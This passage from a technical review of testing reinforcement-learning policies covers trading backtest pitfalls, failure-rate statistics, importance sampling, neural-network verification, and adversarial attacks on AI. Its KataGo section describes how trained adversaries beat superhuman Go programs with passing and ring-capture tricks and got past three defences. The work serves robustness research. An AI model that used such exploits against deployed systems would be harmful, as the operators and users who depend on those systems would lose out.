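The first addition more than halved the return, and stage 6 did no better than profit alone. Saidd lists the terms only for the first and last stages, so the results don't show what any single term did.

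These results are also weak evidence that the full reward is better. Saidd tested every agent on the same data it was trained on and used only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Replacing the learning algorithm, double DQN, with the simpler DQN cut the return under the full reward from 57.1% to 24.6%, a bigger drop than removing all ten extra terms caused.

In a separate comparison in the same study, three years of prices did not reveal the tail risk of adding to losing positions. Doing so pays off if the price recovers, but can wipe out the account if it doesn't. Agents that could add only to losing positions gained 8.9%, and their largest fall from a peak was 4.6%. Agents that could add only to winning positions lost 2.5%, and their largest fall was 5.7%. Saidd had expected the second group to have the smaller falls.

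### How a backtest flatters a policy

Future data can enter a backtest through any number calculated from the whole price record. Suppose a designer scales a stock's price so that its lowest value on record becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the record includes the test period and the scaled price has not yet passed 0.3, the price must later reach 1, more than tripling its distance from the low, and the policy can use this information. To avoid this, the designer can calculate the scaling from the training data alone and test the policy on later prices. Saidd calculated the scaling from the training data but did not test the agents on later prices, so the scaling still reflects prices from later in the period on which the agents were scored.

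The choice of assets can also leak information about the future. Wang and Zhang used 20 of the largest US companies and required complete prices from 2000 to 2020, which excludes every company that failed in those years. They acknowledge this *survivorship bias*.

Correcting data leakage can eliminate a reported excess return. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, describe a machine-learning study that had reported a large monthly alpha. The alpha disappeared when other researchers matched the study's inputs to the dates when investors could first have seen them.

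Another common fault is letting a policy see the day's closing price and then trade at it. If stocks that close unusually low tend to rebound overnight, the policy profits from the rebound in testing, but a real order sent after the close would fill at the next opening price at best. In Saidd's simulator, the agent sees one hour's closing price, trades at the next hour's opening price and receives its reward at that hour's close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025), a repost of a 2020 study, instead fills orders at the closing price.

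That study also assumes that orders have no effect on the market, but a large order uses up the best offers and pushes the price against the trader. If this effect is proportional to the size of the order, a trader who places an order ten times as large loses 100 times as much to it, because they lose ten times as much per share on ten times as many shares. A backtest that ignores this effect can make a strategy that works with $10,000 appear to work with $100 million.

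*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) compares a standard cost model with one in which larger orders move the price further. The more realistic model reversed the ranking of two stock-trading algorithms, lowering PPO's return from 34% to 25% and raising TD3's from 24% to 30%. It also reduced the daily turnover of an untuned version of TD3 from 19% to 1% and its daily costs from $200,000 to $8,000.

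Even small fixed fees matter for a policy that trades this often. At a fee of 0.1%, trading 19% of a portfolio every day costs about 4.8% of its value a year. A backtest that leaves out the fee overstates the annual return by about that much.

A backtest with correct prices and costs can still be misleading if the test period closely resembles the training period. If both are long rises, a policy that has learned to buy after every fall will do well in both. Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, criticise the usual *walk-forward* test because it checks the policy on only one later period, with one kind of market. Mixing periods from different years into the training and test sets gives more variety, but neighbouring days share trends and events, so information can leak between the sets.

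### The best of many trials

A researcher who tries many rewards, algorithms and settings and reports the best result will often report luck. Over one year, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has an average of 0 and a standard error of about 1. If $N$ such strategies are independent, the best is expected to reach about

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,(0.423\,z_1 + 0.577\,z_2).$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds $z_1$ with probability $1/N$ and $z_2$ with probability $1/(eN)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For 100 strategies over one year,

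$$SR_0 \approx 0.423 \times 2.33 + 0.577 \times 2.68 \approx 2.5.$$

Among 100 worthless strategies tested on one year of past prices, the highest measured Sharpe ratio is expected to be about 2.5, which would delight many investors. With ten strategies, the expected best is about 1.6, and with 1,000 it is about 3.3. A longer test lowers these figures because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the expected best of 100 falls to about 1.1.

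The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, turns this threshold into a probability:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\, SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}SR^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $SR$ is the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio per period and $T$ is the number of periods. $SR_0$ must also be per period. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is high when extreme returns are common. To use the formula, a researcher counts every trial, calculates $SR_0$ and checks whether the formula gives a value close to 1.

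For example, suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 over 252 trading days, and its returns follow a normal distribution. If it were the only strategy tried, the estimated probability that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero would be more than 99.8%. Adjusting for all 100 trials lowers the estimate to about 67%, which is far too low to rule out luck.

The number of trials can be large. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 trials before its main evaluation, which covered 139 days. The resulting threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized over 252 trading days. None of its strategies came close to it.

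Researchers who rely on memory will find it difficult to count their trials accurately. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a language model searches for trading strategies, and every candidate passes through one program that records it automatically. The raw count can still make the threshold too strict, because similar trials count for less than independent ones, and any unrecorded trials make it too lenient. The deflated Sharpe ratio also can't correct for a test that uses future data or leaves out trading costs, and its skewness term reflects a crash only if the test period contains one.

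### Measuring backtest overfitting

The *probability of backtest overfitting* asks whether the version that wins in one part of the data also does well in the rest. Gort and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies. For each method, they trained agents with 50 combinations of settings and then followed these steps:

1. Put the returns in a table with one row per time step and one column per combination.
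2. Cut the rows into 14 blocks and choose half of them as the selection set.
3. Find the column with the best performance in the selection set.
4. Rank that column against the other 49 in the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat this for every possible choice of blocks, and calculate how often the winner ranks below the median.

With seven blocks in each half, there are 3,432 ways to choose the halves. If all 50 combinations are worthless, the winner should rank in the lower half about 50% of the time. Gort and colleagues rejected agents for which this percentage was 10% or more.

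They trained on prices from February to April 2022 and tested on May and June, when the cryptocurrency market crashed twice:

| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, their method | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
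| SAC | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten | – | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but their table only weakly supports this. The best agent passed the overfitting check and the worst failed it. However, two of the three agents that passed lost more than the walk-forward agent, which failed, and those two also did worse than holding equal amounts of every coin.

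The check tests whether the choice among 50 versions is stable. If all 50 share a weakness, such as buying heavily before a crash, the chosen version can rank highly every time and still lose money.

The test also used future information. The agents sold everything when an index of market volatility rose above about 90, a threshold Gort and colleagues had calculated from the two crashes in the test period. The equal-weight portfolio had no such rule, so it is hard to attribute even the best agent's lead of 13 percentage points to learning. The backtest also ignored *slippage*, the difference between the expected price and the price a trader gets.

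### Two stock backtests with opposite results

Wang and Zhang reported large gains, but a PPO agent in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) did not beat a buy-and-hold portfolio.

| | Wang and Zhang | *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* |
|---|---|---|
| Test period | 2019–2020 | 2019–2023 |
| Benchmark | S&P 500 index | Equal-weight portfolio, bought and held |
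| Trading costs | None described | 0.05% to 2% per trade |
| Main result | 142% total return for the best agent | 188% at the lowest cost, against 244% for the benchmark |

The benchmark matters most here. Wang and Zhang tested agents on the stocks of 20 companies that had survived and done well, but compared them with an index of about 500 companies. An equal-weight portfolio of the same 20 stocks would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing those companies.

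The best agent's result also depended on how it was trained. DDPG, a relative of TD3, returned 55.5% a year with an alpha of 0.22 when Wang and Zhang trained it once. When they retrained it before each part of the test on all the data available by then, its return fell to 29.8% and its alpha to 0.04. They suggest this happened because they had tuned the first version individually and could not do this for every retraining. A much simpler strategy, which used borrowed money to buy whenever a separate network forecast a rise, had an alpha of 0.20 with half of DDPG's market exposure.

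Wang and Zhang tested ten versions of their agents, five algorithms with and without retraining. If ten independent, worthless strategies were tested over two years, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average by chance, compared with 1.38 for DDPG. The ten versions were not independent, which lowers the 1.1 figure, but any unreported tuning raises it.

In the other study, trading costs do not explain the shortfall, because the PPO agent trailed the benchmark even at 0.05% per trade. The agent beat the benchmark in only one of five periods, May 2020 to December 2021, when prices rose strongly and it gained 145% against the benchmark's 111%. A test on that period alone would have made the agent look successful. In 2022, one of the four periods in which it trailed, it lost 39% and the benchmark lost 29%.

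Buy-and-hold can be easy to beat in a falling market. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), all four deep reinforcement learning agents that traded Bitcoin beat a buy-and-hold loss of 34.3%. Only one made money, with a return of 1.6%, so keeping the cash would have beaten the other three. The algorithm that made money on Bitcoin gained 55.0% on Tesla shares, which rose 16.5% in the test. Each result covers only one asset over one period, so luck could account for much of it.

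### Reviews and forward tests

Pippas and colleagues found that agents in published studies generally beat their benchmarks, across many countries and types of asset. They doubt some of the figures. A Sharpe ratio above 3 is exceptional, but one study reported 21.2 and another 217.68. If the second is an annual figure and returns are roughly normal, a single losing day would be nearly 14 standard deviations below average. Pippas and colleagues suspect that agents with ratios this high traded at prices they had already seen.

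Their review also criticises testing on a few well-known companies that survived, such as Apple, assuming that trading costs are fixed and every order fills, and using benchmarks that receive less information than the agent. Journals and researchers may also prefer to publish successes, so the share of published agents that beat a benchmark is a poor estimate of the share of all attempts that worked.

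Reporting remains uneven in newer work. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems built on language models. Fifty reported keeping training and test data in chronological order, 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, and 47 reported explicit trading costs. Zhu and Cai cite an earlier version of this review, in which only two of 19 systems had a proper chronological split and one had an explicit cost model. Either reporting improved very quickly or the reviewers changed their criteria.

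A *forward test* avoids many of these faults by recording each decision before anyone knows the outcome. Zhu and Cai reviewed public evidence up to August 2026 and found few independently audited records of trading with real money. They describe a study by Carlin and colleagues that collected language models' stock picks every day in advance. The picks leaned towards large, fast-growing companies whose share prices had recently risen, and their returns did not differ significantly from those of similar stocks. Another study found that hedge funds using AI outperformed other funds at first, but that their advantage later shrank.

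These results give little support to the large gains in backtests, but they come from different systems. Language models picked the stocks, and the hedge funds used many kinds of AI. To confirm a deep reinforcement learning backtest, researchers would have to fix the policy, record its orders in advance and compare its returns after costs with those the backtest predicted.

A forward-trading test of a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about four years before the expected result is two standard errors above zero. If the ratio is 0.5, it takes about 16 years. A few months of forward trading can expose an impossible claim or a large hidden cost, but can't distinguish modest skill from luck.

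## Testing a finished policy with random trials and with opponents

A forward test of a trading policy takes years because returns are noisy. Testing a robot for serious failures can take far longer because a fairly safe robot almost never fails. Testers can run the policy in randomly chosen conditions and count the failures. They can also search for conditions that make it fail, or train an opponent to defeat it.

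### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 1,000-trial tests would end without a failure.

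For a robot that works continuously, the same argument gives a bound of $3/t$ failures per hour after $t$ hours without one. Showing that the robot fails less than once per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000 robots running the same policy. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/t$, so the fleet would have to run for 4.7 million hours in total.

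The test is also hard to pass. A robot that fails on average once per million hours has only a 5% chance of getting through three million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28 million hours.

The rule assumes independent trials. If a tester runs 1,000 trials in ten warehouse layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the robot fails, the test contains only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the share of bad layouts is then 26%, not 0.3%.

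The count applies to one policy in one mix of conditions. Suppose 1% of the three million hours were on wet floors. Those 30,000 hours give a bound of one failure per 10,000 hours, so the guarantee becomes 100 times weaker if the robot moves to a warehouse where the floor is always wet.

The count of test trials must restart from zero after a policy is retrained, because the new weights can fail where the old ones succeeded. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, retrained a policy for simulated two-armed robots and used the new version only in the 124 of 1,000 test attempts that looked risky. It fixed 19 failures and introduced 8 new ones. A version retrained on randomly chosen demonstrations fixed 16 and introduced 13. When the retrained policies handled every attempt, they failed 16.3% and 20.7% of the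 time, respectively, compared with 14.4% for the original. These policies learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but policies trained on rewards also need new tests after retraining.

### Making rare failures more common

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the scarcity of dangerous events as a central obstacle to making self-driving cars safe. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

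One response is to search for failures directly, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that cause failure. They also don't give a failure rate. *Importance sampling* does. The tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If situation $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in use and $q(s)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

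$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a robot drops half the heavy boxes it carries over a wet floor, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 trips. The true failure rate is 0.005%, and 1,000 random trips would probably include no failure. If the tester instead uses this combination in half of the 1,000 trips, about 250 trips fail. Each failure has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002/1{,}000 = 0.005\%$. Its standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Random testing would need almost seven million trips to be as precise.

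This precision and the gain in efficiency apply only to the failure that the tester knew to look for. The other 500 trips took place in ordinary conditions, and even if none of them failed, the $3/n$ rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% in those conditions, 120 times the estimate.

He and colleagues trained a small network to supply that knowledge. Their simulated four-legged robot failed in only about one of every 2,800 runs on randomly chosen terrain. The network learned from earlier runs which terrain was risky, and the test used that terrain more often while leaving every type some chance of selection. However, uneven weights reduce the effective number of trials. When He and colleagues tested a real arm that picks up a banana, their 50 weighted trials gave only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones. Even 12 trials without a failure would leave a failure rate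 of up to 22% possible.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test autonomous vehicles by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. They built a simulation of ordinary traffic with 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 recorded on Michigan roads. They then trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres near the car under test, and corrected the crash rate for how unlikely those manoeuvres are in ordinary traffic. They report that this speeds up testing by orders of magnitude.

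Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles in this test, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Simulating ordinary traffic would also have revealed this, since 33,000 miles would include about 100 crashes. The faster method matters more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would crash only about 100 times in 33 million miles. The test also exposed faults that nobody had listed in advance, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

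The gain depends heavily on how rare the failures are. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) made importance sampling over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, but they tested it on models that generate sequences, not on robots. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose each test condition based on earlier results to map how well real robots perform as object positions and camera views change. This typically reduced the number of trials needed by at least 20–40%, in experiments totaling 2,331 trials.

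### An opponent that beats KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, learned by playing against itself. As with AlphaGo, its reward for winning closely matches the true objective. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines.

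In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained a second network, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. They could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

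The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule about when to pass, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The trick also works without the passing rule:

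| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, while a later estimate is 10%.

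The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness. People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

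Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the trick. KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would perform against strong players, but none of the players it had faced played like the adversary.

### Three defences that failed

An amateur can easily stop the ring attack by first capturing the small group of stones that the attacker has to keep inside the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of making a Go program as hard to fool as a person.

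KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) began from positions in which the attack was under way. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it, most of them with larger or differently shaped rings. One used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

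For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the program and training its adversary. They then trained a separate adversary to check the final program.

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a ring that spans much of it, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

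| Defence | Program's search (visits) | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Share of program's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 5% |
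| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 72% of games against undefended KataGo using 10 million visits, but no new adversary did as well against the two defended versions using 65,536 visits. The nine rounds also weakened ordinary play, and undefended KataGo beat the program they produced in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

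The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much training an attack requires, because Tseng and colleagues trained that program only briefly and put more training into the adversary. It is still good evidence that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness, since the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer without any retraining. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that neither side would create.

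Defending against one fixed adversary takes little computation, but new adversaries keep finding variations that the program hasn't learned to handle. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so Tseng and colleagues suggest finding less compute-intensive ways to generate many different attacks.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They played 720 games against the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's own defence had also looked successful until someone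 trained a new adversary against it.

### Weak spots in simulated football

A tester can also look for situations a policy handles badly, without training a new opponent. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a policy that controls a team's ten outfield players in a football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin.

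The search varied the starting positions of the players and the ball. It compared TiZero with 51 reference policies, of which 48 were versions saved during TiZero's training and three were simple bots supplied with the simulator. From each starting position, a reference policy played against TiZero for 128 steps, about 4% of a full match, and TiZero also played against itself. Scoring first counted as 1, conceding first as −1 and no goal as 0. Subtracting TiZero's result against itself from the reference policy's result gives an estimate of TiZero's regret, the amount it loses by not playing better.

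The method, called MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the starting position with the highest estimated regret for TiZero so far. It then moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and replaces the stored position if the new one has a higher estimated regret.

Random starting positions revealed almost no weaknesses in TiZero, because it was better than the reference policies in most of them. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a generally weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when a better position was available, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them with the ball.

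The regret figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is an average of only four attempts and MADRID keeps the highest, much as a researcher might keep the best of many backtests. The mistakes on video are still real failures, but the search could place players anywhere, so it doesn't measure how often TiZero would face these situations in a normal match.

### Failure rates and worst cases

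Random trials estimate how often a policy fails under stated conditions, while a successful adversary proves that the policy can fail, so neither can replace the other. KataGo loses 97.3% of its games against one very weak player and almost none against strong ones, so a single failure rate would mean little without a description of the opponents.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety than a successful attack is of a weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against their nine-round program, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. A tester with only that result might have called the program safe at this level of search, yet the last adversary in the series beat the same program at the same setting in 59% of games. A failed attack may mean only that the attacker's training got stuck, whereas a mathematical proof, where one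 is feasible, covers every input in a stated region.

In a warehouse, nobody arranges the parcels to make the robot fail, so how much a worst case matters depends on how often it occurs by chance. If a fleet handles ten million parcels a day, a shape that makes the robot fail and occurs once in a million parcels causes ten failures a day. If the shape occurs once in a trillion parcels, it causes one failure in about 270 years, and the engineers can probably ignore it.

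A policy can fail on cases that differ only slightly from ordinary ones. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot policy fail, and finds them for grasping, precise insertion and opening drawers. Real objects vary in shape, so a warehouse robot could encounter similar ones without an opponent choosing them. Such a search is useful, but engineers still have to estimate how common the bad shapes are to judge the risk.

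Markets are more like Go than warehouses are, because other traders can profit from a policy's mistakes. A trader who finds a situation in which the policy reliably overpays has a reason to recreate it as often as possible, so a mistake that was rare in testing can become common in use. Byrd's spoofing agent was in effect an adversary trained against the fast traders in its simulated market.

Wang and colleagues name automated trading as an area where failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences, but they tested only Go. An attacker in a real market would face more obstacles. Wang and colleagues could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A trading firm keeps its policy private, and anonymous order data make it hard to tell which orders the policy placed. Each probe would also cost the attacker money, and the firm can switch the policy off after a few losses. These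 obstacles protect the firm only partly, since the human expert learned the ring attack from game records alone and the adversary won some games against programs it had never trained on.

A backtest can't reveal this kind of weakness, but a firm could freeze its policy in a simulated market and train adversaries to profit from it. It could repeat the test with new adversaries after every retraining. The results would depend on how realistic the simulated market was, and a failed attack would be only weak evidence that the policy was safe.

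## Proving properties of a policy mathematically

A mathematical proof about a policy covers every input in a defined region, including inputs that no tester would think to try. But someone has to define that region and the unsafe outputs exactly, and the calculation may take too long to finish.

### Checking a single decision

The survey by Marzari and colleagues begins with a problem that leaves out the environment. Let $f$ be the policy's network, $\mathcal{X}$ a region of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

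$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ such that } f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

For a robot facing an obstacle, $\mathcal{X}$ could contain all distance readings within 5 centimetres of the true ones, and $\mathcal{Y}$ all outputs in which "forward" scores higher than "left" and "right". Any unsafe input is a counterexample that engineers can inspect. If there are none, the property holds throughout $\mathcal{X}$.

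A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5).$$

$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a cart's two sensor readings, and a negative $y$ steers the cart into a wall. We want to prove that $y \ge 0$ whenever $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.2.

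An exact solver splits each ReLU into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it isn't. Here $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.2 and $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is at least 0, so only one of the four combinations is possible. In that case $x_1$ cancels and $y = 0.5 - 2x_2$, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, so the property holds. In a larger network, a good solver can discard most combinations in large groups, but the work can still grow exponentially.

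*Bound propagation* avoids listing the cases. The simplest version calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit from those of the units before it:

| | $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.5 | $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Second unit | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Bounds on $y$ | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |

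The bounds for the whole region are correct but too wide. For $y$ to reach −0.1, $x_1$ would have to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second. Splitting the region at $x_1 = 0.5$ raises the lower bound to 0 in both halves, which proves the property. With $n$ equal slices of $x_1$, the lower bound is $0.1 - 0.2/n$, which approaches the true minimum of 0.1 as $n$ grows.

Such bounds contain every output the network can produce and usually some that it can't. If they don't overlap the unsafe set, the policy is safe throughout the region. If they lie entirely inside the unsafe set, every input in the region produces an unsafe output. A partial overlap, such as −0.1 to 0.5 here, is inconclusive, and the verifier has to split the region or use tighter bounds.

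The best current tools propagate bounds that are linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the cart example, this preserves the formula $0.5 - 2x_2$ and gives the exact range without splitting. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, the tool encloses the ReLU function between two lines, which introduces some error. It can then treat the two signs as separate cases. This is often better than splitting the inputs, since halving the range of every pixel in an 84-by-84 image would create $2^{7056}$ regions.

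### Why some networks are hard to verify

Verification is hard in the worst case because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem called 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the value of a clause with terms $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ as

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3),$$

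which is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. Two more units per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is zero at both ends of that range and positive between them. If "unsafe" means that every clause is true and every variable is exactly 0 or 1, each unsafe input is a solution to the puzzle.

Any 3-SAT puzzle can be encoded as a neural network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Katz and colleagues (2017) used such an encoding to show that deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete, or as hard as 3-SAT. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT puzzle.

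These results don't prove that verification needs exponential time. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT does, but Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that assumption with a method that also counts the solutions. This has not yet helped verifiers in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a similar algorithm from OpenAI is still an exhaustive search on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

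### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

A verifier that answers only yes or no gives the same answer whether a policy fails at one point or almost everywhere. If the cart's engineers required $y \ge 0.2$ instead, the verifier would report only that a violation exists. Since $y = 0.5 - 2x_2$, the requirement fails whenever $x_2$ is above 0.15, which is half the region.

To calculate this share for larger networks, Marzari and colleagues use a verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, they halve the region and repeat until every piece is entirely safe or unsafe. In their two-input example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points were unsafe, or 87.7%. This figure isn't the chance of a failure in use, because it weights all inputs equally, while a policy may spend most of its time in a tiny part of the region.

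In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) timed four methods on neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. Each method had to identify the inputs for which the first of nine advisories scores highest. These inputs aren't necessarily unsafe, but the calculation would be the same if they were.

| Method | Share of the true region found | Wrongly included | Average time |
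|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (proved, incomplete) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

Probability accounts for only part of the speed-up. PREMAP proves every piece of the region it returns, yet it was about 500 times as fast as the exact method because it could stop at 90%. The two probabilistic methods were 20 to 40 times as fast as PREMAP.

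RF-ProVe draws random points from a candidate box and accepts the box only if all of them have the desired output. By the same reasoning that applies to a test run without failures, about 1,380 points give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is correct. That confidence applies to each box separately, so if a thousand candidates were each just under 99.5% correct, about one would pass by chance.

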